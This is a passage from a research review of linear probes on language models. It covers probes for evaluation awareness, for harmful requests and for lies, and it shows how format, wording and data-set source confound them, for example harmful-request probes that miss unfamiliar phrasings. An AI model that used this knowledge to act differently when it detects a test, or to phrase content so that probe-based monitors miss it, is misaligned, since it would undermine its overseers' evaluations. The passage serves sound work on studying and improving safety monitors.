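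Exam questions are also more formal than chats, so Devbunova tested the effect of register separately from that of format. She had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the chat requests in an impersonal, academic tone but leave them as free text. The standard probe classified almost none of these as tests. When the rewrites combined the academic tone with the exam format, it classified 88% to 91% as tests, slightly fewer than with the exam format alone, so its classifications here depended on format rather than register.

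A formal tone could have moved the scores a little without changing any classification, because the percentages only count prompts that cross the probe's threshold. The academic rewrites also covered only one formal register, and they presumably lacked wording typical of exam questions, such as "which of the following". Still, the difference is large, with format changing the percentage from 0% to 94.5% and tone producing no visible change.

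### What the paired probe may have learned

Devbunova concludes from the second row of the table that a probe can learn the real distinction once format no longer predicts the label. The numbers fit this conclusion, but they also fit a less interesting explanation.

All the conversational test items come from MuTual, and Devbunova used only the first line of each dialogue, leaving out the question and answer options that made it a test. The remaining line is everyday talk, such as "Did you manage to get tickets for Saturday?" (an invented example). Little in such a line seems to mark it as a test, yet the paired probe classified every one correctly. MuTual lines are also shorter than the other prompts, and Devbunova did not match their length. The probe was trained and tested on items from the same four sources, so it could have scored 100% by recognising MuTual.

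A similar shortcut exists for the exam questions. DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the ones that counted as ordinary use, and the ones that counted as tests came from published benchmarks. The 7.2% may therefore reflect a difference between DeepSeek's questions and those in the benchmarks.

One of Devbunova's additional experiments supports this reading. Both probes classified all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as ordinary use. Researchers wrote these free-text harmful requests to test whether models refuse, so they count as evaluation by Devbunova's definition. A probe that had learned to recognise this purpose in any format should have classified some of them as tests. Llama-3.1-8B may not recognise them as tests, and then there would be nothing for a probe to find. But in that case it is even less clear what the model could have recognised in the MuTual lines.

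Training on MuTual and testing on a different set of conversational test items would settle the question, much as Scherbakov and colleagues held out a genre or a story generator. Until someone does this, the evidence that standard probes follow format is much stronger than the evidence that paired training fixes them. Both results also come only from linear probes on a single 8-billion-parameter model.

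### Models that go by format themselves

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, reused Devbunova's four sets of prompts but asked the models to classify the prompts instead of using probes. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's AUROC fell from 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts to 0.491, about chance, on the crossed prompts. The best of 32 runs reached only 0.622. Some of this decline is probably unavoidable, because no model can be expected to identify an isolated MuTual line as a test. The results within exam format are more informative. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B classified more than 90% of the real exam questions correctly but almost none of the rewritten chat requests, so they too relied on format.

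Format may be more than a confound, because a model may use it to identify tests. If a model relies on lettered options in this way, a probe that detects them will often match the model's classification, but that match has little value because anyone can see the options without looking inside the model. A useful probe has to give the right answer when the format is misleading and the model still classifies the prompt correctly.

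Larger models may depend less on format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts and explain their answers. In models below 5 billion parameters, the format of the task and artificial-looking details such as made-up websites accounted for over 90% of the reasons given. Near 12 billion parameters, the share was about 60%, and the models more often recalled a specific benchmark or reasoned about the purpose of the prompt. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but the trend suggests that results from an 8-billion-parameter model may not apply to the strongest current systems.

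### Thirty-six framings of the same tasks

Another way to remove the exam format is to keep the task the same and change only its framing. Noël did this with the 36 pairs of framings described earlier, each made up of an announcement of a test and a description of ordinary use, to find out whether the choice of wording changes what a researcher concludes about the models.

The score for a model is the one used in earlier studies:

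S = maximum over layers of | AUROC − 0.5 |

The AUROC measures how well the direction separates the two halves of the SAD prompts at a given layer. Because of the absolute value, a direction pointing the wrong way counts as much as one pointing the right way. Noël computed S for four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and correlated it with the logarithm of model size.

The table shows three of the 36 pairs. They use the same announcement of a test, in which human supervisors monitor a trial, and differ only in how they describe ordinary use.

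| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service that answers requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who wrote the first description would report that evaluation awareness grows with model size, while one who wrote the last would report that it shrinks. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Two published studies disagree in the same way. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) reports a positive relationship, and *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts with Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) reports a negative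 one. Both values lie within the range Noël obtained by changing the wording.

A correlation over four models could easily be noise. In the last row, for example, the whole trend comes from the smallest model, and the other three scores are within 0.002 of each other. Noël therefore split the SAD prompts into two halves and fitted the 36 trends separately on each. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after a standard correction for the smaller samples. So the trend depends on the framing and is repeatable with new prompts, although this test does not show whether it would hold for four other models.

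The directions also differ from each other, as the cosine of 0.37 between different pairs of framings showed earlier. Noël found that about 27% of this variation was common to all 36 directions, 40% was specific to the announcement of the test, and 32% to the description of ordinary use. The common part is the best candidate for a concept of being tested, but it would also contain anything else that all the framings share, such as mentions of monitoring on only one side of the contrast.

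Register may contribute to the disagreement. The announcement of the monitored trial, which is 57 words long, and the description of the app service each address the model as "you" once. The description of the agent is about as long as the announcement but does so five times. Second-person pronouns belong to the involved end of Biber's first dimension, so the register gap seems to vary from pair to pair. The scenarios differ more obviously, since a long job for an absent user has little in common with a private chat. Noël's design holds the task constant but doesn't separate the effects of register and scenario.

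### Why more framings help and more prompts do not

Noël used generalizability theory, a method from educational and psychological testing, to find out whether evaluation-awareness scores have a problem that can also arise when several examiners rank the same four students. If the examiners disagree because they value different things, having every student write more essays for one examiner won't produce a fair ranking, but adding examiners might.

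Consistent differences between models across framings and prompts accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. A much larger share came from changes in the models' ranking from one framing to another. Agreement among the rankings of the four models under the 36 framings was 0.066, where 1 means the order was the same under every framing.

The reliability of a comparison between models is then

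reliability = M / (M + F/k + P/n + R/(kn))

where M is the variance due to the model, F is the variance from framings that favour different models, P is the same for prompts, and R is the remainder. The study uses k framings and n blocks of prompts. A reliability of 1 would mean that a repetition with new framings and prompts gives the same ranking, and 0.80 is a common target.

The formula shows why the two remedies are so unequal. Increasing n shrinks P/n and R/(kn), but leaves F/k untouched. In Noël's data F was 13.4 times as large as P. If we set M to 1, the published results imply that F is roughly 46, P about 3.4 and R about 5, which gives these values:

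| Framings (k) | Blocks of prompts (n) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.43 |
| unlimited | 4 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.65 |

With one framing, using a thousand times as many prompts makes almost no difference. More prompts help only when there are enough framings for P to matter. The table somewhat overstates reliability because it treats framings as independent. Thirty-six pairs made from six announcements and six descriptions share their parts, and Noël found that ignoring this overlap more than doubles the estimated reliability of the full design.

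Existing studies typically use one framing, but according to Noël, a study needs about nine if models really differ as much as the published scores suggest. Given the differences Noël measured among the Qwen2.5 models, no number of framings would reach 0.80 with the prompts available.

### Scores from meaningless directions

Because S takes the best layer and ignores the sign, even a useless direction will score above zero. To find out how far above, Noël used the data Manek released. Manek's direction is an average of 204 differences, each between two answers to the same question. The random sign flips described earlier turn this average into a direction unrelated to evaluation.

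The meaningless directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, and the meaningless directions averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on which of two prompt layouts Noël used. For the smallest model, the published score was 0.211 and the averages were 0.148 and 0.206. Manek's released code contains both layouts and doesn't record which one produced the published numbers. One model scored clearly higher than its meaningless directions with one layout, and two other models did with the other layout.

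An arbitrary direction will usually separate tests from ordinary use to some degree, because the two halves of the SAD prompts differ in so many respects that their activations are far apart along many directions. In Noël's measurements, the average AUROC of an arbitrary direction at a single layer was about 0.60. Choosing the best of 24 to 36 layers raises the figure further. A score of 0.2, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.7, is therefore weak evidence of anything specific to evaluation.

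In Noël's reanalysis of the two published studies, the trend that Chaudhary and colleagues reported across 15 models barely changed after a correction for choosing the best layer. The correlation fell from 0.600 to 0.561. Noël couldn't apply the stricter test, which uses meaningless directions, because it would have required their contrast sets and new runs of models with up to 70 billion parameters. Manek's main claim in the other study was that the best layer changes depth as models grow. When Noël resampled the prompts, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the model's depth, and in one case across 83%, so the data can't show whether model size has this effect.

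Noël also checked a second concept, refusal, using a common data set of harmful and harmless instructions. Word counts separated these with an AUROC of 0.993, the same as for the SAD prompts, and length alone gave 0.799, compared with 0.595 for SAD. Across both concepts, only 3 of 11 combinations of model and concept beat the meaningless directions by more than two standard deviations. This doesn't show that the refusal directions carry no information about refusal, because their AUROCs were near the maximum of 1.0, which left little room for a larger margin. However, a near-perfect score on this data set can reflect surface differences at least as easily as a score on the SAD prompts can.

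The study's main limitation is that its variance figures come from four models in one family, too few to estimate well how much models differ. Noël repeated the design on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models. Both positive and negative trends appeared again in each family, but the model's share of the variance was 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2, so the earlier figure of 0.8% does not hold generally. Noël also wrote the framings for the experiment, and wordings taken from published studies might vary less.

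The scores are also limited because they all measure how well a direction separates the SAD prompts, which, as we have seen, differ mainly on the surface. Some framings may score well simply because their directions overlap with the direction for multiple-choice questions. Better test data could raise the share of the variance that is due to the model. Noël draws conclusions only about what this kind of score can show, not about whether models represent being tested.

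### Matched pairs and signals that survive controls

Other 2026 studies do report a real signal. Heidari and colleagues built their direction from 16 pairs of prompts matched in topic, style and length. One prompt in a pair might begin with "You are talking to a real user:" and the other with "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". In each of six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the direction separated benchmark prompts from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Random directions did worse, which partly answers the concern about meaningless directions.

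Heidari and colleagues derived the direction from matched pairs but tested it on unmatched text, comparing prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, with chats from WildChat. They acknowledge that these differ in topic, style and length, but argue that a direction from matched pairs is unlikely to depend on such features. This is plausible for features that don't vary within the pairs. But the words "AI evaluator" and "real user" also differ in formality and bring to mind different kinds of text, so the direction could still favour prompts that resemble a technical document. They used the same 16 pairs for every direction, and Noël's results suggest that other wordings might have produced a rather different one.

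Heidari and colleagues also compared the probe's score with explicit remarks about testing in the models' outputs. Across prompts, the correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. However, more than 93% of the outputs contained no such remark, so the comparison had few positive cases. When the researchers steered the models by pushing activations toward the "evaluator" side, three of four models talked about tests more, by up to about 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale. The direction therefore influences what the model writes, although a vector built from the word "evaluator" might do this by making related words more likely.

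Nayan and colleagues make the strongest claim for a signal that doesn't depend on format. They trained a probe on the original SAD prompts and tested it on rewritten versions of other SAD prompts. The models were less accurate on the rewrites, with Gemma 2 9B falling from 0.575 to 0.338, but the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above. They conclude that the rewriting affects a model's answer but not its internal representation.

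This is the same collection whose two halves can be told apart by counting words. The mildest rewrites were neutral paraphrases, which keep the subject matter. A paraphrased multiple-choice question about a model's own situation still asks about that situation, and a paraphrased request for help with an email still asks for that help. A probe that had learned to distinguish these two kinds of content would therefore also have worked on the paraphrases. The rewriting does rule out dependence on exact phrases.

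Their steering experiment is harder to explain away. Adding a direction at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed its results on three tasks, and random vectors of the same kind had no such effect. But steering toward "evaluation" unexpectedly made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. When Nayan and colleagues instead told 35 models in the prompt that a grader would assess the response, average compliance fell by 4.8 percentage points. If the direction represented the belief that a test is under way, we would expect steering to lower compliance too. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the prompt result is an average over many models and the steering result comes from one, but they raise doubts about what the direction represents.

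### A model that marks the tests it recognises

All these studies label a prompt by its source or wording, which does not show whether the model recognised a test on that occasion. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to mark its answers when it does. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe they are in a test. Further training taught the model not to mention tests in its reasoning but still to print the sign.

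The sign depends on more than format. On MMLU questions, the model printed it 99.7% of the time, but only 0.1% of the time when the system prompt (the instructions given before the conversation) stated that this was not an evaluation. On the harmful requests in HarmBench, the rate rose from 5.0% to 94.3% when the system prompt stated that this was an evaluation. A probe that detects only exam format would miss both changes.

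Donnelly and colleagues tested whether ten probes, all built on the original model, could predict the sign before it appeared. Four were directions from contrasting prompts, and their median AUROCs over four sets of prompts were between 0.45 and 0.56. One of these directions came from the same 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues used. In Heidari's study, the direction from those pairs separated benchmarks from chats at above 0.7, but here it predicted recognition with a median of 0.485, no better than guessing. The models differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but we would expect this pattern if the direction separates kinds of prompts without tracking recognition.

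The same direction did reach 0.931 on one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). Its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this opening word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. When Donnelly and colleagues read the activations slightly later, at the start of the model's reasoning, the direction's score dropped to 0.427.

The best of the ten probes, with a median of 0.661, was trained on the original model's reasoning by comparing passages that mention a test with passages that don't. This avoids the contrast between exams and chats, but a probe trained on a model's own writing may pick up changes in how the model writes. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) report a small experiment in which GPT-5.2's range of vocabulary and message length changed with what they told it about being observed.

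These results come from one specially trained model. The training may have changed its activations enough that probes built on the original model work less well, and the sign is a form of disclosure that an ordinary model wouldn't make. Steering toward "evaluation" with the direction from the 16 pairs still raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.2%. The direction can evidently push the model toward or away from treating a prompt as a test, but it doesn't reliably detect when the model does so on its own.

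## Detecting harmful requests

Companies that run chatbots want to catch requests for help with crime or violence before the model answers them. A probe can do this with little extra compute because it uses activations that the model computes anyway. It learns from a contrast set of harmful and harmless requests, and researchers usually take each half from a different public collection.

The harmful half of a contrast set often comes from AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions, and the harmless half from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions for training models. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computes the difference of means between 450 AdvBench prompts and 450 Alpaca prompts and calls it a "refusal direction", following a method Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026)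 also subtracts the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, but calls the result a "harmfulness direction". We can't determine from the subtraction which name is right, because a model usually refuses the harmful requests and answers the others.

The two halves also differ in surface features such as wording and sentence form. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, quotes "Suggest methods for obtaining and using firearms illegally" from AdvBench and "What is the difference between hardwood and softwood?" from Dolly, another collection of harmless prompts. The first is a command and the second a question, and only the first contains a word like "illegally". Length can also differ, and the word counts that Noël used on one such data set separated its halves almost perfectly. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports similar results for related tasks, with a classifier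 based only on word frequencies reaching an AUROC of 0.90 on toxic text and 0.98 on attempts to manipulate a model.

### Familiar and unfamiliar lists

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes built this way detect harm at all. The researchers used seven collections of harmful requests and four of harmless ones, and trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on the last layer's activation at the last token. Accuracy was above 98% when the test requests came from the same two collections as the training requests.

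They then trained probes on Alpaca and one harmful collection and tested them on three collections that were not used in training. The table gives the range of accuracies across seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

| Harmful training data | Same collections | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
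| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

In the worst case, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 0.0% because the probe classified every HarmBench request as harmless. Random guessing would get about half of them right. Accuracy on Dolly fell by only 4 to 21 points. The probes seem to have learned what one list of harmful requests looks like and to treat most other text as harmless.

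Besides surface features, another possible reason is that the lists may cover different kinds of harm, so a probe that had learned to recognise one kind could miss another. In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an exploratory report on the model Olmo 3 7B, Maruyama and Pace found that the direction for privacy violations stayed well apart from the directions for violence and other crimes throughout training.

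Accuracy also depends on the threshold. If every score is lower in a new data set, harmful requests can fall below the threshold and be missed, even when they still rank above harmless ones. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a data set in which both safe and unsafe prompts contain alarming words, caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, OR-Bench. Wang and colleagues report accuracy but not AUROC, so their figures don't distinguish a bad ranking from a badly placed threshold.

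### Bomb and bread

Wang and colleagues next trained naive Bayes classifiers, which add up the evidence from individual words or short word sequences, on the same data. Accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and mostly exceeded 95%. As with any surface baseline, this shows that a shortcut exists but not that the probes used it. Also, some of these words are legitimate evidence of harm, such as "bomb" in "How to make a bomb".

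To test the probes, they next had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that relied only on harm should classify the new sentence as harmless. Across three models, four harmful collections and two harmless ones, accuracy fell by 63 to 91 percentage points. The probes classified between 63% and 92% of the harmless sentences as harmful.

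GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless sentences, with instructions to keep the meaning but use different phrases and sentence structures. The bread example might become "What steps are involved in baking a loaf?" (an invented paraphrase). Accuracy rose again to between 83% and 100%.

The accuracies in the table below are for probes trained on Alpaca and either AdvBench or HarmBench. The last column illustrates the logic with an invented score, which gives 4 points for the harmful list's sentence frame and 2 points for actual harm, and classifies anything above 3 as harmful.

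| Request | Harmful | Frame of the harmful list | Accuracy | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How to make a bomb" | yes | yes | 99–100% | 6 |
| "How to make a bread" | no | yes | 21–37% | 4 |
| The bread request, paraphrased | no | no | 83–100% | 0 |
| The bomb request, paraphrased | yes | no | not tested | 2 |

The replacement experiment is better evidence than the word classifier because it tests the same probe while changing the harm and keeping the frame nearly constant. It shows that the frame is often enough for a request to be classified as harmful. But we can't conclude from the drop in accuracy that the probes ignored harm, because the invented score responds to harm and is still consistent with all three results. It ranks the bomb request above the bread request in either frame, but its threshold is in the wrong place to separate them.

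The recovery after paraphrasing is harder to interpret. If the probes treat most unfamiliar text as harmless, they will classify harmless paraphrases correctly whether or not they can detect harm. Wang and colleagues never paraphrased the harmful originals, so the fourth row of the table is empty. Testing those paraphrases would show whether the probes can detect harm in an unfamiliar frame.

Even if the original wording caused the errors, we don't know which part of it did. Wang and colleagues attribute the errors to "instructional patterns". But a paraphrase by GPT-4o changes the opening words, the grammar, probably the length, and the register, since model-written text has its own style. The replacements could also be odd. For example, the instructions to GPT-4o gave "lauder clothes" as a substitute for "launder money", and a sentence like that resembles neither half of the training data.

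### An untrained model as a control

Maruyama and Pace reused these altered data sets and measured AUROC at 39 points in Olmo's training. They took the difference of means between BeaverTails, a collection of harmful prompts, and Alpaca. On new prompts from the same two sources, the AUROC was already about 0.9 near the start of training, when the model could not have learned anything about harm. Its activations were essentially a random transformation of the input tokens, which was enough to separate the two collections.

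The result changed when they compared harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench with GPT-4o's harmless versions of them in the same frame. The untrained model's AUROC was between about 0.5 and 0.7, and it generally increased during training. The frame can't explain that increase, so the later directions must carry some information about the content of the request. That information may be about harm or only about which words tend to occur in harmful text.

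High scores appeared early in training again with the paraphrased harmless sentences. Paraphrasing only the harmless side had given the two halves different sentence structures, which created a new shortcut. Maruyama and Pace also had a language model rewrite harmful and harmless test prompts with different vocabulary. The early AUROC fell to roughly 0.6 to 0.8, but it was high again by the end of training. This partly fills the gap left by Wang and colleagues, although the rewritten prompts kept much of their original sentence structure.

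Additional checks by Wang and colleagues also suggest that telling the lists apart takes little computation. Probes on the first layer reached 94% to 98% on familiar data but failed on new data much as probes on later layers did. Other types of classifiers made the same errors on the bread sentences.

When the researchers asked three of the models whether a request was harmful, accuracy was between 96.5% and 100%. They conclude that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to use this knowledge. However, they asked about the ordinary collections, not the bread sentences, so the models could have relied on some of the same shortcuts.

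### Alarming words and the form of a request

In their last main experiment, Wang and colleagues tested the probes on the safe questions in XSTest, such as "How to kill a Python process", which is about stopping a computer program. The probes classified 40% to 80% of these questions as harmful. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes also respond to trigger words.

This is likely, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the words. "How to kill a Python process" also has the same form as "How to make a bomb". The bread sentences, from which GPT-4o had removed the alarming words, produced even more false positives. A fair test would compare "How to kill a Python process" with "How to stop a Python process" and change nothing else.

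One small self-published experiment, *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger*, varied the form of a sentence separately from its content. It used 20 groups of four sentences: a harmful command, a neutral command, a harmful statement and a neutral statement. In a typical pair of commands, one asked for a tutorial on making a bomb and the other for a tutorial on making a candle. Across nine models, whether a sentence was a command or a statement affected the score much more than whether its content was harmful or neutral (partial η² of 0.638 versus 0.083, where 1 is the maximum).

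The result concerns a different kind of direction, one derived from pairs of replies such as "I can't" and "Of course" instead of from requests. The comparison is also uneven, because turning a command into a statement changes the whole sentence, while replacing "bomb" changes one word.

The experiment then built a second direction from harmful and neutral commands, and the form of the sentence still dominated the scores. This direction was the first principal component of the differences between the paired commands. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, and here the average difference is what the harmful commands have in common. If the code did this, it removed the harm signal before computing the direction. The experiment therefore shows that the form of a request can strongly affect such scores, but it doesn't show that harm lacks its own direction.

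### Training on many collections

An obvious remedy for a probe that learns to recognise a single data set is to train it on many. Fomin combined 18 data sets containing 105,000 prompts in total, including harmful requests, attempts to manipulate models, and ordinary questions and emails. In each run, Fomin left one data set out of training and used it as the test. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 on prompts from the data sets used in training and 0.912 on prompts from the one left out. The gap was between 8 and 16.5 points in four models.

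Broader training helped with some collections much more than others. On AdvBench, the probe detected 90.8% of the harmful requests, compared with 15% to 42% for the probes that Wang and colleagues trained on the same model. On HarmBench, it detected 42.8%, compared with 7.5% to 29%. The two studies also differ in other ways, so the variety of the training data may not explain all of the improvement. Fomin also found that using activations from a slightly later token raised the HarmBench figure to 65%.

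Another classifier identified which data set a prompt came from using SAE features, with 96.6% accuracy. About two thirds of the data sets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognising the source of their prompts was enough to label them. Fomin also measured how the probe's weight on each SAE feature changed when one data set was left out. For 14 of the 50 most important features, there was a data set whose removal cut the weight by at least half or reversed its sign.

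Switching off all 14 of these features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, and removing the 16 directions that best identified the data sets lowered accuracy on new data by 1.75 points. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The other features may carry the same information, and the directions that identify a data set partly overlap with those that indicate harm.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, kept the broad training data but added an instruction to classify the user's message, so that the model would be classifying when they recorded its activation at the end of the instruction. This raised the average AUROC on unseen data sets by up to about 4 points. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", with gains of 3.6 and 3.8 points respectively on Llama-3.1-8B. Citing Wang and colleagues, they do not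 claim that their probe detects harm itself.

Developers can at least make the test harder by using data that differs from the data used to build the probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes training on traffic from one Google product and testing on traffic from another. Among harmless prompts that tend to cause false alarms, it used only non-coding ones to set the threshold and only coding ones for the final test. This procedure would expose a threshold that works for only one kind of text.

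### Matched requests

A researcher can pair each harmful request with a similar harmless one instead of adding more lists. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tests probes on 70 such pairs, matched by topic and form. The harmful request in a pair can score higher than its partner, but scores overlap across pairs, so a probe may rank two similar requests correctly and still be of little use as a filter. With a threshold chosen on AdvBench and the safe half of XSTest, a probe on a Llama model blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests. This result resembles the invented score in the table above.

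Pairs can have their own surface differences, because a writer may use the same few words again and again to make a request harmless. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) describes a running count designed to prevent this. The project started from 183,660 harmful requests in 31 public sources and gave them harmless counterparts. For each word, the count was

debt = pairs with the word only on the harmful side − pairs with the word only on the harmless side

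Once a word appeared in 30 more pairs on one side than on the other, the writing model had to use it more on the side where it was less common. The most lopsided words included "own", "published", "properly" and "never", none of which has much to do with harm. Someone simply reading the pairs would probably have missed these imbalances. But the count covers only single words and pairs of words, so it could miss a difference in sentence structure.

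The results in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* show how much a probe's performance depends on the choice of harmless prompts. On XSTest, where alarming words appear in both the harmful and the harmless prompts, the probes clearly outperformed a word-based classifier. On OR-Bench, their advantage shrank. At the default threshold, they flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, but also 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

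### Separating harm from refusal

Even when harmful and harmless requests have similar wording, a direction that separates them could represent either harm or refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, varied the two independently by including the model's mistakes. They collected harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, along with harmful requests that it refused and harmless ones that it accepted.

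The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers that the chat format adds after the request. At each token, they computed one cluster for refused harmful requests and one for accepted harmless requests, then checked which cluster was closer to the model's mistakes, meaning the harmful requests it accepted and the harmless requests it refused.

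| Token | Accepted harmful requests | Refused harmless requests | Activations group by |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the request | near refused harmful | near accepted harmless | harm |
| End of the prompt | near accepted harmless | near refused harmful | refusal |

A contrast of harmful and harmless requests can give a direction for either concept, depending on the token. However, the design does not control for wording. If the harmful requests the model accepted came from the same lists as those it refused, the two groups would share a style as well as a concept, and either could put them in the same cluster.

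Steering provides evidence that is harder to attribute to wording. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which harm and refusal would have opposite effects. They added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

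The cake example alone is weak evidence about the refusal direction, because the model already answers "No" without it. In the bomb example on Zhao and colleagues' slides, the model normally answers "Certainly", and the refusal direction changes this to "No". The direction that makes a model refuse can therefore also make it describe a dangerous request as harmless.

In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to help. The researchers agreed that their refusal direction may mainly produce words typical of refusals rather than represent a decision to decline. The name "refusal direction" may therefore overstate what the direction represents, as the name "harmfulness direction" can.

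The angle between the two directions seems to depend on the model and the layer. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of about 0.1 for Llama 2. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compared the harm direction with the change in activations that accompanies refusal in a multilingual model, and found a cosine no higher than 0.10 at any layer. *HARC* (2026), however, found the two directions closely aligned in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and furthest apart in the late layers.

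Directions that are nearly perpendicular can still be causally linked. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) swapped parts of the activations between matched requests in OLMo-3. Swapping a single harm direction affected refusal about as much as swapping a wider set of directions for moral content, but the model's moral judgements changed more as the set grew. Refusal therefore appears to depend on a narrow signal of harm in OLMo-3, whereas in Llama-3.1-8B it depended on broader moral content.

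The distinction also affects how we should count false positives. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) shows that adding one alarming word to a harmless prompt was enough to make a model refuse it. A probe that flags "How to kill a Python process" is wrong about harm but may correctly predict that the model will refuse.

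## Detecting lies

A lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so a model that gives a wrong answer out of ignorance isn't lying. Because a lie and an honest mistake can look the same in text, researchers have trained probes to detect lying from a model's activations. As with detectors for harmful requests, the training data is difficult to build, because it is hard to collect two sets of text that differ only in truth.

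### What changes along with truth

The simplest contrast set consists of true and false statements, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" and "The city of Krasnodar is in South Africa". True statements are also usually more probable as text, as Marks and Tegmark found with similar sentences about cities. If the statement answers a user's factual question, the false version also fails to do what the user asked.

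Other researchers keep the statement constant and change the instruction. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version, in which one system prompt asks the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other asks it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers insert the same fact as the model's response to both prompts and train a probe to tell which prompt came before it. They discard the last five tokens of the response, so the probe gets "The blue whale is the" without the words that would make the statement true or false. The two halves of the contrast set differ only in the instruction, and neither needs to contain a lie.

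Role-play sets use short scenarios that give a character a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. The character's motives and situation therefore differ between the truthful and deceptive scenarios, and the vocabulary probably differs too.

Paired answers keep the whole prompt constant. In DolusChat, a data set of about 65,000 scenarios that Cundy and Gleave published in 2025, the system prompt gives the model some facts, a user asks a question, and each scenario has one truthful and one deceptive reply. The prompt can't reveal the label, but the replies still differ in more than truth. The truthful reply agrees with the system prompt, while the deceptive one contradicts it or leaves something out. The facts at issue are often embarrassing, such as a data leak or a failed inspection, so the truthful reply also tends to contain more bad news.

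Some researchers add a follow-up question such as "Did you lie?" and read the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer. This changes the position at which the probe is applied, but the examples still have to come from one of the contrasts above.

### The same answers under one persona prompt

Role-play can separate truth from the properties that usually accompany it, because a model that plays a flat-earther is following its instructions when it says that the Earth is flat. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested lie detectors in this situation by having Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answer 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in character. The models wrote all 8,916 responses themselves, whereas an earlier study had put such statements in the user's turn.

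The 15 personas all have false beliefs. Five are from the real world, such as an astrologer, five are from fiction, such as a British wizard, and five are from history, such as a medieval physician. The system prompt names the persona but doesn't say how to answer, as in "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist." When asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged on a film set, the assistant replies that evidence and expert consensus confirm the landing, while the conspiracy theorist replies that the government obviously faked it. A language model and then the first author checked that the assistant's answers were correct and the personas' answers were clearly false.

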